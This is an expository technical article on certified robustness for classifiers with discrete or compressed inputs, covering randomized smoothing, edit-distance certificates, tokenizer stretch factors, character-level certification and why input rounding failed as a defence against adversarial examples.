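# Certified robustness bounds for classifiers with discrete or compressed inputs

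## What a robustness certificate promises

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a classifier gives the same answer for every input within a stated distance of a given one. A classifier is any program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as email into spam and legitimate mail, or photographs into kinds of animal. Interest in these proofs comes from a weakness of learned classifiers. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) credits its discovery to two research groups working independently in the early 2010s. They found that a small, deliberately chosen change to an input can flip the answer, and that sometimes no person would notice the change. Inputs altered in this way are called adversarial examples. Researchers then proposed defences and showed that they stopped the known attacks, but many of these defences failed when someone built a better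 attack. A certificate also covers attacks that nobody has built yet, as long as they stay within the stated distance.

Much of the work on certificates deals with images, treated as lists of real numbers. Words, bytes and graph edges are discrete, and many systems round or compress an input before classifying it. Certificates for such inputs need a new definition of a small change and a reworked method of proof.

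### A spam message with two extra words

*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) includes an example from SpamAssassin, a public collection of email. An attack program called Clare inserted two words into a real spam message, and an undefended filter then classified it as legitimate. The paper's filter labels the altered message spam with a certified radius of 3, meaning that no combination of up to three word insertions, deletions and substitutions changes that label. The original message is only two deletions away, so the filter must label it spam too.

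The filter receives an input x and returns a class f(x). The perturbation set B_r(x) contains every input within distance r of x. A certificate at radius r is a proof that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in B_r(x), and the certified radius is the largest r for which the method in use produces such a proof. The true robust radius, by contrast, depends only on the distance from x to the nearest input with a different label. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) defines a certification method as one that proves a lower bound on the true robust radius.

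The filter computes its certificate around the message it receives, which an attacker may already have altered. For most distances this makes no difference, because the distance between the original and the altered message is the same in both directions. But if the attacker can only insert words, recovering the original requires deleting them. As Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) point out in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, the certificate therefore has to cover deletions.

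A certificate establishes that a label is stable but not that it is correct. A filter that marks every message as legitimate has an unlimited certified radius everywhere and catches no spam. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* why this matters for security. A certificate measures the distance to the nearest change of class, so an input that an attacker has already pushed into the wrong class can also have a certificate. In the spam example, the guarantee is useful only because the filter labels the original correctly and the attacker made no more than three edits.

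### Sound methods and exact methods

A proof method is sound if it never certifies a prediction that can change within the radius. It is exact, or complete, if it also certifies every prediction that cannot change. A certificate from an unsound method guarantees nothing. Exactness is desirable but usually requires too much computation.

Testing a classifier on every possible edit of an input is infeasible. The average SpamAssassin message has about 228 words, and Huang and colleagues assume a vocabulary of 50,265. There are 25,878 ways to pick two positions in such a message and about 2.5 billion ways to fill them with new words, so some 65 trillion messages differ from the original in exactly two words. The number grows with every further edit. Even when each entry of the input is only a 0 or a 1, Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) note in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly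 Smoothed Classifiers* that a black-box check of the classifier needs exponentially many predictions. Using the classifier's internal structure helps on small networks, but in *SoK*, a survey of the field, Li, Xie and Li (2020) list exact verification of neural networks as NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time.

Most practical methods therefore give up exactness and keep soundness. One of the simplest is interval bound propagation, which replaces each number in the network with a range and computes the resulting ranges layer by layer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) uses it in training. Suppose a toy filter computes the score (x + 0.5) − x and answers "spam" when the score is positive. The score is always 0.5. If x can be anywhere between 0 and 1, the first term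 ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 and the second from 0 to 1, so interval arithmetic puts the difference between −0.5 and 1.5. Because the lower end is negative, the method issues no certificate, even though no value of x can change the answer. The error comes from treating the two occurrences of x as if they could vary independently. The amount by which a certificate understates the classifier's robustness is called its slack.

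A missing certificate can mean that the classifier is fragile or that the proof method is weak. Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A network may be hard to fool even if we have no way to prove it. A linear classifier is trivial to certify, because the distance from a point to its decision boundary has a simple formula, but that distance may be tiny.

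Some methods offer a weaker form of soundness. Those that rely on random sampling are sound only with a probability that the user chooses, such as 99.9%. Zargarbashi and colleagues weaken the guarantee further by replacing a computationally heavy certificate with a faster test. They bound the test's share of false approvals, at 5% in their main experiment on the photograph collection ImageNet, but this bound is an average over all future inputs and does not hold for any individual image. Certifying an image with the test takes one run of the network instead of 1,950, while the share of images certified falls from 70% to 56%.

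### Three accuracies and their order

To compare classifiers one needs a single number for a whole test set, and three are in use. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that the method certifies at r. True robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly and whose label really cannot change within r. Accuracy under attack is the share that it still labels correctly after a particular attack has searched the same perturbation sets. They always stand in the same order:

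certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

The left inequality restates soundness. The right one holds because a correct label that cannot change survives every attack, and a weak attack may also fail to flip some labels that a stronger one would.

Suppose a filter correctly labels 970 of 1,000 test messages. A method certifies 700 of those 970 at two edits, and an attack limited to two edits flips 150 of them. Certified accuracy is then 70%, accuracy under attack is 82%, and the true robust accuracy is between the two. A tighter proof would raise the lower figure and a stronger attack would reduce the upper one, but the two figures alone are not enough to determine which is further from the true value. *SoK* describes attack as over-estimating and verification as under-estimating the same quantity. The lower figure can be much too low. *Cascading Robustness Verification*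 (2026) reports that networks trained against attacks often do well when an exact method checks them, while common inexact methods fail to certify some of the same inputs.

The upper figure, accuracy under attack, can also mislead. Huang and colleagues ran five attacks on an undefended spam filter that classified 97.6% of unaltered messages correctly. Its accuracy fell to 94.8% under BAE-I, which inserts words, and to 36.2% under TextFooler, which substitutes them. The attacks make different kinds of edits, so these results don't estimate the same quantity, but anyone who had run only BAE-I would have thought the filter was nearly immune.

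The ordering also depends on all three figures referring to the same classifier, perturbation sets and test inputs. Some studies count attack survivors only among inputs that the classifier got right before the attack. In the example above, that means dividing 820 by 970 instead of 1,000, which raises the figure from 82% to 84.5% and makes the gap look wider than it is.

### Four ways to measure a change

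The Hamming distance, also written ℓ0, is the number of positions in which two inputs of equal length differ. "Claim your free prize" and "claim your cash prize" are at Hamming distance 1. "Claim your free prize" and "now claim your free" are at distance 4 because every position differs, even though the second phrase only adds a word at the front and drops one at the end.

Edit distance handles this case better. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other, and for the same two phrases it is 2. It also works for sequences of different lengths, for which Hamming distance is undefined. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, call the distances usually used for images fundamentally incompatible with discrete sequences of varying length. A certificate for substitutions alone would not cover Clare's two inserted words.

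The customary distances are ℓ2 and ℓ∞, which apply to lists of numbers. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, or the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest absolute difference. If three pixel values go from (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) to (0.5, 0.1, 0.9), the differences are 0.3, −0.4 and 0. The ℓ2 distance is then √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, the ℓ∞ distance is 0.4, and the Hamming distance is 2 because two values changed.

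The same number can allow different amounts of change under different distances. An attacker who may move each of 100 features by 0.25 stays within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.25 but can reach an ℓ2 distance of 2.5. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares attacks under an ℓ∞ limit with certificates at the same numerical ℓ2 radius, and rightly calls the result a consistency check. The ordering of the three accuracies does not apply to this comparison.

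### Discrete inputs and compressed inputs

An input is discrete when each of its entries comes from a finite list of values. An email is a sequence of words from a vocabulary. There is no word halfway between "free" and "prize", so adding a little random noise to a word makes no sense. A digital photograph is also discrete, since each pixel usually takes one of 256 levels. Lee and colleagues write such levels as 0, 1/K, 2/K, ..., 1, and apply their certificates to both images and molecules. Hamming and edit distances are whole numbers, so a certified radius of 2.7 edits is equivalent to a radius of 2.

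An input is compressed when an encoder e turns the raw input x into a representation e(x) with fewer numbers, and the classifier uses only e(x). The encoder may be a fixed projection that reduces the 784 pixels of a small image to 50 weighted sums, or the first layers of a neural network, which condense an image into a short list of learned features.

Compression maps different raw inputs to the same representation. If e averages two pixels, then (0.2, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.4) both become 0.4. The raw inputs are 0.28 apart in ℓ2, but no classifier that takes only the average as input can separate them. A radius measured on e(x) is therefore a different quantity from a radius measured on x. Rounding has the same effect because it maps a range of raw values to one level. An encoder that projects and then rounds produces an input that is both compressed and discrete.

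### Randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise

The best-known way to certify a large classifier is to change the classifier. Randomized smoothing takes an existing model, the base classifier f, and builds a new one from its votes. It makes many copies of the input x and adds to every coordinate of each copy an independent random number from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The base classifier labels each copy. The most frequent label is the answer of the smoothed classifier:

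g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + noise) = c) is largest

Let p be the vote share, the probability that the base classifier gives the winning class on a random copy. If p is above one half, g gives the same answer at every input closer to x in ℓ2 distance than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With σ = 0.5 and a vote share of p = 0.95, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.645, so R is about 0.82. With the same noise, R is about 0.34 for a vote share of 0.75, about 1.16 for a share of 0.99, and 0 for an even split.

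The formula works because the noise clouds around two nearby inputs overlap. If the input moves by a distance d, the vote share can fall, but never below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example a move of 0.5 leaves at least Φ(0.645), about 74% of the votes, and only at 0.82 does the guaranteed share reach one half. (The floor itself comes from comparing how likely each noisy copy is from the two inputs.)

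Earlier researchers had proved guarantees for Gaussian smoothing, first with tools from differential privacy and then from information theory, but their radii were smaller than necessary. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the formula above and showed that it is tight. For any shift longer than R, some base classifier with the same vote share has a smoothed version that changes its answer, so proving a larger radius requires knowing more about f than its votes. Their general version, R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), also uses the vote share p_B of the runner-up class. It reduces to the formula above when the runner-up takes all the remaining votes.

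On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues chose the best noise level for each radius. Certified accuracy was 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, with σ = 0.25. Larger radii needed more noise, and certified accuracy fell to 37% at radius 1 and 19% at radius 2 (both with σ = 0.5), and to 12% at radius 3 (with σ = 1).

With pixel levels from 0 to 255, a radius of 1.0 covers an attack that changes one pixel by 255, 100 pixels by 25 each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 each. Raising σ increases the radius for a given vote share, but the extra noise obscures the image, so the base classifier makes more mistakes. On unaltered images, the smoothed classifier was right 67% of the time at the lowest of the three noise levels, 57% at the middle one and 44% at the highest. No one can compute a neural network's vote share exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image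 and accepted a 0.1% chance of error.

### The guarantee belongs to the vote

The radius R applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to the base classifier f used alone. Suppose the input is a single number, x = 0, and f returns "spam" everywhere except between 0.01 and 0.02, where it returns "legitimate". With σ = 0.5, about 0.8% of the noisy copies land in that gap, so the vote share for "spam" is 0.992 and the certified radius is about 1.2. But a shift of just over 0.01 changes the output of f. The certificate is conservative even for g, which returns "spam" for every input because the gap never contains a majority of the noisy copies.

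Conversely, a base classifier may classify x and every point close to it correctly but give most noisy copies of x another label. In high dimensions these copies are far from x. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 coordinates, and noise with σ = 0.5 moves it by an ℓ2 distance of about 194. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images.

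The spam filter works the same way, but it deletes words at random instead of adding Gaussian noise. Its radius of 3 applies to the vote over many shortened copies of the message, so an operator who saves time by running the underlying language model once on the full text loses the guarantee. Linear classifiers with two classes are the exception. Most noisy copies of x fall on the same side of the boundary as x, so g and f are the same function, and R equals the exact distance from x to the boundary.

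## Choosing the space in which changes are counted

The spam filter's radius of 3 is measured in words, but a spammer types characters. Similar mismatches occur whenever an encoder transforms the raw input before it reaches the classifier. A credit model may receive zeros and ones in place of "married" and "single", and an image model usually receives rescaled pixel values. A proof about the representation e(x) then has to be translated into a statement about the raw input x, because the attacker edits x.

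### Carrying a certificate back through an encoder

Write the classifier as f(x) = h(e(x)), where h is the part that receives the representation. Suppose a certificate shows that h returns the same class for every representation within distance R of e(x). Then f returns the same class for every raw input in the set

S = {x′ : distance(e(x′), e(x)) ≤ R}

This holds because if x′ is in S, then e(x′) is within R of e(x), so f(x′) = h(e(x′)) = h(e(x)) = f(x).

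The set S can have an awkward shape, and most users want a radius. For that we need a stretch factor, a number L such that

distance(e(x′), e(x)) ≤ L · distance(x′, x)

for every x′. If x′ is within R/L of x, the right-hand side is at most R, so x′ is in S. The raw certified radius is therefore at least R/L, or R/L rounded down if raw changes come in whole numbers.

Suppose the encoder averages two pixels, and the certificate at (0.2, 0.6) holds as long as the average moves by at most R = 0.1. Changing the pixels by a and b moves the average by |a + b|/2, which is at most 0.707 times the ℓ2 length of the change. So L = 0.707, and the raw radius is 0.1/0.707, or about 0.141. Raising both pixels by 0.1 is a change of exactly this length and moves the average by R, so no larger ball fits inside S. But S also contains the pair (0.8, 0), which has the same average and is 0.85 away. The radius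 R/L is therefore safe to report, but it can leave out most of what the certificate covers.

The two distances can be of different kinds. Brau and colleagues note that the derivation of certificates based on stretch factors doesn't require an ℓp distance or an image. When the raw distance counts edits, bounding the effect of a single edit is enough. An input d edits away is reached by d single edits, each of which moves the representation by at most L, so together they move it by at most L · d. The single-edit bound must hold for every edit of every input along the chain. An average measured on sample texts is therefore not a stretch factor, and a certificate built on one would be unsound.

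None of this is necessary if the proof is already in raw units. When randomized smoothing alters the raw input and then encodes each altered copy, the encoder is part of the base classifier, and the radius measures changes to the raw input.

### Bits, categories and grey levels

On vectors of zeros and ones, each changed entry adds 1 to the sum of squared differences. A Hamming distance of r is therefore an ℓ2 distance of √r, and an ℓ2 radius of 2 covers four flipped bits. Lee and colleagues use the same conversion for images with values between 0 and 1, where changing r values moves the image by at most √r. Cohen and colleagues report certified accuracies on ImageNet of 37% at ℓ2 radius 1 and 19% at radius 2, so these accuracies also hold against an attacker who can set one or four colour values, respectively, to any value in that range.

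Categories usually enter a model as a one-hot code, which has one bit per category and sets only the applicable bit to 1. With three colours, red is 100 and blue is 001. Changing the category flips two bits, so L = 2, and a certificate for r bit flips covers r/2 category changes, rounded down. Certificates for two and three flips therefore both cover one category change.

Many of the inputs that such a certificate covers cannot occur. With ten categories, 56 bit patterns lie within two flips of a given valid code, but only ten of them are valid. The other 46 have zero, two or three bits set. *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (2021) avoids this in a verifier for tree ensembles by requiring each group of bits to represent exactly one category. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, keep separate budgets for bits that the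 attacker sets and bits that the attacker clears. Changing one category sets one bit and clears another, so a certificate with a budget of m for each covers m category changes without also having to cover 2m newly set bits. Their method can also treat the category as a single value with K options, so that each change counts once.

Grey levels allow more choice of encoding. An ordinary binary code writes level 127 as 01111111 and level 128 as 10000000, so the smallest change in brightness can flip all eight bits. A Gray code orders the bit patterns so that neighbouring levels differ in exactly one bit. In the usual version, 127 is 01000000 and 128 is 11000000. A thermometer code for k levels has k − 1 bits and sets the first j to 1 for level j. Moving a pixel by t levels flips exactly t bits, so going from black to white flips all k − 1.

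| Code for a pixel with 256 levels | Most bits flipped by a one-level step | Most bits flipped by any change of one pixel | What a certificate for 8 flips covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 2 | 2 | any change to 4 pixels |
| Ordinary binary | 8 | 8 | any change to 1 pixel |
| Gray | 1 | 8 | any change to 1 pixel, or 8 one-level steps in total |
| Thermometer | 1 | 255 | 8 one-level steps in total |

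The Gray code has a small stretch factor L, but R is likely to be small too, because a single bit flip can change a pixel's level by a large amount. Black (level 0) is 00000000 and white (level 255) is 10000000, so they are one flip apart. A certificate for a single flip at a black pixel therefore has to cover level 255 as well as levels 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63 and 127. The classifier may well change its answer for one of those, and then there is no certificate even for a one-level step. The thermometer code avoids this problem because its Hamming distance equals the number of levels moved. It is a good choice against attackers who shift many pixels slightly, but a poor one against attackers who overwrite a few.

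### Radii that contain no other input

A positive certified radius guarantees nothing if it is too small to reach any other valid input. The values of an 8-bit image, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, are multiples of 1/255 (about 0.0039), so two different images differ by at least 1/255 in some colour value. An ℓ∞ or ℓ2 ball of radius less than 1/255 around an image therefore contains only that image, and every classifier, however fragile, has such a certificate at every image. A larger ℓ∞ radius effectively rounds down to a whole number of levels. For example, a radius of 0.01 is 2.55 levels, so it covers changes of up to two levels in each colour value.

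This problem quickly disappears with the ℓ2 distance because small changes add up. A radius of 0.5 equals 127.5 levels, which lets an attacker change 16,256 colour values by one level each.

Rescaling can hide an empty radius. Many image models subtract a mean from each colour value and divide by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, this step has a stretch factor of 4, and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01 measured after it is only 0.0025 in the original units. That is less than one level. (An attacker who alters the scene in front of the camera isn't restricted to whole levels, so for that attacker the radius is small but not empty.)

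The threshold is higher for one-hot codes. Two different categories are √2 apart in ℓ2, so a radius of 1.4 covers no change of category. This matters for tabular data, where ℓ2 is a common choice. *TabAttackBench* (2025) lists papers that combine one-hot codes with the ℓ2 distance. In its own tests, one-hot encoding significantly affected how many features an attack changed.

In language models, the gap between neighbouring inputs is even wider relative to the radii that researchers certify. A language model turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies properties of the small model BERT-tiny when every number in the embeddings can change by up to 0.001. Among the model's 30,522 tokens, the closest two are 0.030 apart in ℓ∞, and the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour is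 0.106. Replacing any token with another therefore moves the embedding outside the certified radius, so the certificate guarantees nothing about changes in wording. It is meaningful against attacks that alter the embeddings directly, which the paper states are its target and describes as the standard threat model in work on verifying transformers.

### One character, several tokens

A tokenizer is an encoder that cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The simplest kind cuts at spaces. Changing a letter then replaces one word. Deleting a space merges two words into one, which takes a substitution and a deletion, and inserting a space splits one word into two, which takes a substitution and an insertion. One character edit therefore causes at most two word edits, so the stretch factor L is 2, and a certificate for three word edits covers one character edit.

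Modern language models mostly use smaller pieces. Byte-pair encoding, which GPT-2's tokenizer uses, starts from single characters and applies a ranked list of merge rules, each of which joins two neighbouring tokens. If the only rule joins a and a, the text "aa" becomes the single token aa. Inserting a b between the letters gives "aba", where the rule no longer applies, so the tokens are a, b, a. This one-character insertion therefore amounts to three token edits, a substitution and two insertions.

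A typo can also change the number of tokens, which is a separate problem for certificates based on Hamming distance. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies language models against a given number of modified tokens at fixed positions. A typo that splits a token makes the sequence longer, so the altered text is outside the perturbation set at every radius, whatever the value of L.

Typical effects are large too. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) measured the edit distance between token sequences before and after random noise for five tokenizer families. At a noise level of 0.1, word edits changed the sequence by 9% to 11% of its length and character edits by 66% to 86%. Part of the difference may be because changing a tenth of a text's characters takes several times as many edits as changing a tenth of its words. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) reports the same problem one step later, in the embeddings.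 Most word edits stayed within the region that the paper's training method protects, while many character edits landed outside it. Deleting a letter often splits the word into unfamiliar pieces, whereas changing a letter's case typically leaves the word as one token.

These observations describe typical edits, but a certificate must hold for the worst one. Nidhögg (2026), in *The Left Ripple of Byte-Pair Encoding*, proves a bound for merge lists in which every rule that produces a token comes before every rule that uses it. With m rules, one character edit causes at most (m + 1)(m + 2)/2 token edits. For m = 1 this gives 3, which the example above attains. No bound proportional to m is possible, because with some merge lists one character edit can cause roughly m²/10 token edits.

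GPT-2's list meets the condition and has 50,000 rules, so L is at most about 1.25 billion. A finer version of the theorem depends on how many rules join two copies of the same token. GPT-2 has 244 of these, which lowers the bound on L to about 12 million. This bound is still useless, because a message of 1,000 characters has at most 1,000 tokens and we already know that an edit can't change more than about that many.

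The actual tokenizer probably spreads changes less far, because it first cuts the text into pieces such as words and numbers and merges only within each piece. Nidhögg does not model this step, but notes that limiting the length of the pieces would also limit how far a change can spread. Consider a tokenizer that cuts at spaces, keeps each space as its own token and rejects any text with a word of more than 20 characters. One edit then affects tokens spanning at most 21 characters, for instance when deleting a space joins two short words, so L is at most 21. This is a valid stretch factor, but a certificate would have to cover 21 token edits to cover one typo, and published radii for text are closer to two or three.

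For a given text, we can do better by using the set S directly. A message of 1,000 characters, with 95 printable characters to choose from, has about 190,000 variants at one edit. Running the tokenizer on all of them takes little compute because the neural network isn't involved. If the largest token distance found is no more than R, the message is certified against any single-character edit. Two edits would produce billions of variants, too many to check this way.

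No published classifier certificate appears to use either route, and the closest recent work counts other kinds of change. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) bounds the effect of k token changes on a model's output by multiplying stretch factors, but its attacker only chooses among tokenizations of one fixed string and never alters a character. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) studies SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly alters the characters of a prompt before the language model receives it. The paper counts the characters of the attack string that the defence changes. Its guarantee assumes that the attack rarely succeeds once that count reaches k, so it is not a worst-case certificate. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), Chen, Wei and colleagues include random character changes among the defences they analyse, but the radii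 they highlight, such as an average of 2.02 for a safety detector built on GPT-4o, count token substitutions. They also note that a single extra space can produce a very different tokenization. In the 2026 text experiments of Zargarbashi and colleagues, the smoothing still deletes tokens.

### Certificates counted in characters

The other option is to drop the tokenizer and give the classifier text one character at a time. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) certifies such classifiers against any mix of character insertions, deletions and substitutions. Its method, LipsLev, applies the stretch-factor rule to every layer of the network.

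Interval bound propagation is hard to apply here because it requires an input of fixed length. Even if the attacker can only replace characters, the range at every position must include the whole alphabet, because any position may be changed. The resulting box contains every sentence of that length, and no useful classifier assigns them all the same label.

LipsLev instead measures distance between sequences of vectors with an extension of edit distance. Inserting or deleting a vector adds its norm to the distance, and replacing one vector with another adds the norm of their difference. The first layer turns characters into embeddings, so one character edit changes its output by a distance of at most M, the largest norm of any embedding or of any difference between two embeddings. Each later layer is a convolution, which slides a window of q positions along the sequence and multiplies the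 vector at each window position by that position's matrix. A changed vector is multiplied by all q matrices as the window moves, so the layer multiplies distances by at most the sum of the matrices' norms. Setting negative numbers to zero and summing over positions at the end do not increase distances.

The last step compares the winning class with each rival class. The margin is the winning class's score minus the rival's score. One character edit changes the margin by at most G, the product of all the layer factors and the norm of the difference between the two classes' weights. The certified radius is the smallest value of the margin divided by G across all rivals, rounded down. If the embedding factor is 1.1, a single convolution has matrices of norm 0.6 and 0.5, which sum to a factor of 1.1, and the weight difference has norm 1.5, then G = 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.5, or about 1.8, and a margin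 of 4 certifies two character edits.

Multiplying worst cases tends to produce a large G, so Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained their networks to keep it at 1. On AG-News, a news topic dataset, certified accuracy was 38.80% at one character edit and 13.93% at two. Computing the certificate takes a single run of the network and is about four orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods. The radii are small, and the networks are convolutional ones much simpler than a modern language model, but the guarantee is deterministic and is stated in edits to the characters a person types.

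For now, giving up the tokenizer lowers accuracy on clean inputs. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) compared models with 7 billion parameters on programming problems, using five altered versions of each problem and counting the worst result. The share of problems solved fell from 32.9% to 14.9% for the model with a tokenizer, and from 26.2% to 18.7% for the model that received raw bytes. The byte model was therefore worse on clean problems but better on altered ones. These results cover particular alterations and are not certificates, but they suggest that some of the fragility comes from the tokenizer.

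### What can the attacker edit, in which unit, and at what length?

The perturbation set should follow from the attacker's abilities. Whether the proof is convenient comes second.

The certified radius can depend heavily on which edits the attacker is allowed to make. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) derives separate radii for different sets of edits, for a smoothed classifier that deletes parts of a sequence at random. With a deletion probability of 0.9 and a vote share of 0.95 on the sequence that the classifier receives, the same model has a certified radius of 21 if the attacker can only insert elements, 6 if the attacker can only delete them, and 5 if the attacker can insert, delete and substitute them. Similarly, an attacker on a social network may be able to add links, remove them or both, so Bojchevski and colleagues set separate budgets for additions and removals.

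Changes should be counted in the smallest unit that the attacker can change independently. For a spammer this is a character, and for someone who picks answers from a menu it is a category. A larger unit, such as a whole machine instruction instead of a byte in malware analysis, gives a stronger guarantee per edit, but only if the attacker has to work in that unit. If the classifier needs a different unit, L converts between the two, and if L is in the millions, the certificate should start from the raw input.

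Whether an input's length can change is the easiest question to overlook. Hamming distance fits fixed-size images and forms well because their pixels and answers cannot be inserted or deleted. Text, programs and logs can grow and shrink, so they need edit distance.

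## What rounding the input guarantees by itself

Attacks on images usually make small changes to many values. Rounding the values before classification looks like a natural defence because it erases small differences. Rounding is an encoder, and for some inputs it gives a certificate that holds for every classifier.

### The distance to the nearest cell edge

Rounding divides the range of values into cells and replaces each value with the centre of its cell. Let Δ be the width of a cell, and let the attacker change each entry of the input by at most ε, with ε smaller than Δ. An entry farther than ε from every cell edge stays in its cell. Any other entry crosses at most one edge, so it moves at most to a neighbouring cell.

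If no entry of x lies within ε of an edge, then the rounded input T(x) equals T(x′) for every x′ in the perturbation set. The classifier receives the same input whatever the attacker does, so its answer cannot change. The proof takes one subtraction per entry and also works for a network with random weights.

Suppose the scale from 0 to 255 is divided into cells 0–31, 32–63 and so on, so that Δ = 32, and an input has entries 16, 50 and 112. The nearest levels in another cell are 16, 14 and 16 levels away, respectively. The certificate therefore covers all changes of up to 13 levels per entry. If the second entry were 63, a change of one level could move it into the next cell, so the certified radius would be zero regardless of the other two entries.

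### Half the entries can move

Photographs have thousands of entries, and some of them are almost always near an edge. With ε = 8, the attacker can push levels 32 to 39 of the cell 32–63 into the cell below and levels 56 to 63 into the cell above, which is 16 levels out of 32. If values are spread evenly, about half of all entries can change cell. The exact share is 44%, because the first and last cells have only one edge to cross. An image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 entries. Taking the share as one half, about 1,536 of them can change cell, and each of these then changes by 32 levels instead of 8. The ℓ2 distance between the original and the altered image can grow from 443 levels before rounding to 1,254 after it.

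The attacker cannot choose the direction of these jumps, because an entry near the upper edge of its interval can only jump up. If values are evenly spread, rounding gives a linear classifier no protection on average, because it reduces the number of entries that change but makes each change proportionally larger. Suppose all the weights have the same magnitude. Without rounding, the attacker moves all 3,072 entries by 8 levels in the harmful direction, a total of 24,576. With rounding, only about 768 entries can jump in the harmful direction, but each jumps by 32 levels, so the total is again about 24,576.

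MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, consists of 28 by 28 greyscale images whose pixels are nearly all black or close to white. Rounding each pixel to black or white puts the only threshold in the middle of the range, where few pixels lie, so a small perturbation can change few of the rounded values.

### Reported robust, then broken

Researchers first proposed rounding as a defence based on experiments. In *Feature Squeezing* (2017), Xu, Evans and Qi hypothesised that ordinary colour depths carry irrelevant detail, and that removing bits would give attackers less room to alter an image without harming the classifier's accuracy. Their method rounds the colours, smooths the image, and flags an input as an attack if the classifier's outputs on the original and simplified versions differ too much. In their first tests, simplification alone stopped 84% to 100% of the attacks, but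 those attacks were not designed to get around the defence.

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack that takes rounding into account. The attack altered an image in small steps, rounded the result after each step to check whether the classifier got it wrong, and restarted from many random points. It defeated rounding to one bit on every MNIST image tested and rounding to three bits on every CIFAR-10 image. Rounding did force the attack to make larger changes. The average ℓ2 change rose from 1.38 to 3.86 on MNIST and from 0.214 to 0.945 on CIFAR-10, though He and colleagues still considered these changes small. With three-bit rounding on MNIST, the average was 1.43, almost the same as without rounding.

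*Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman et al., 2018) rounds each pixel and passes it to the network as a thermometer code. With ten levels, 0.72 and 0.75 both become 1111111000, because both lie between 0.7 and 0.8. On CIFAR-10, combining this encoding with training on attacked images raised the best accuracy under the strongest attack known at the time from 50.00% to 79.16%.

A better attack lowered this figure. Most attacks use the gradient, which measures how the network's error responds to a small change in each pixel. A rounded value is constant inside its cell, so its gradient is zero and the attack cannot use it. To get a usable gradient, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, ran the network with the real rounding step and replaced that step with a smooth approximation only when computing the gradient. For changes of up to 8 levels on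 CIFAR-10, accuracy with thermometer encoding alone fell from 50% to 0%. With training on attacked images, it fell from 80% to 30%. The encoded network did worse than one with the same kind of training and no encoding, which kept 47%, because the encoded network had trained against a weak attack.

Altered images made for a different network reduced the encoded network's accuracy to 67%, while an attack with full access to the encoded network reduced it only to 80%. This was a warning sign, because full access should never make an attack weaker.

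Careless evaluation can also make rounding look more effective than it is. Many attack programs compute real-valued pixels, and saving the result as an ordinary image file rounds them. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) tested 20 open-source tools and found that this rounding affected 14 of them, with attack success rates falling in some cases from 100% to 10%. Even after the successful attacks, *Discretization based Solutions for Secure Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks* (Panda, Chakraborty and Roy, 2019) reported large gains from reducing 256 pixel levels to 4.

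### Which images rounding can help

*Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) tests rounding on five image datasets with a version of the smooth-approximation attack. The table gives the results for ordinarily trained networks, first without rounding and then with it.

| Images and largest change per entry | Levels after rounding | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
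|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 0.3 of the range | 2 | 99.2% → 98.8% | 0% → 75.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing, 0.1 of the range | 2 | 91.2% → 77.2% | 0% → 38.1% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 2 levels | 8 | 95.0% → 83.7% | 4.2% → 9.1% |
| GTSRB traffic signs, 8 levels | 8 | 97.4% → 95.1% | 7.8% → 18.3% |
| ImageNet photographs, 1 level | 8 | 94.5% → 88.1% | 27.5% → 30.8% |

MNIST was the only dataset on which rounding helped much and did little harm. For networks already trained on attacked images, rounding the input to two levels raised accuracy under attack from 92.7% to 97.3% on MNIST but reduced it from 71.5% to 66.5% on Fashion-MNIST.

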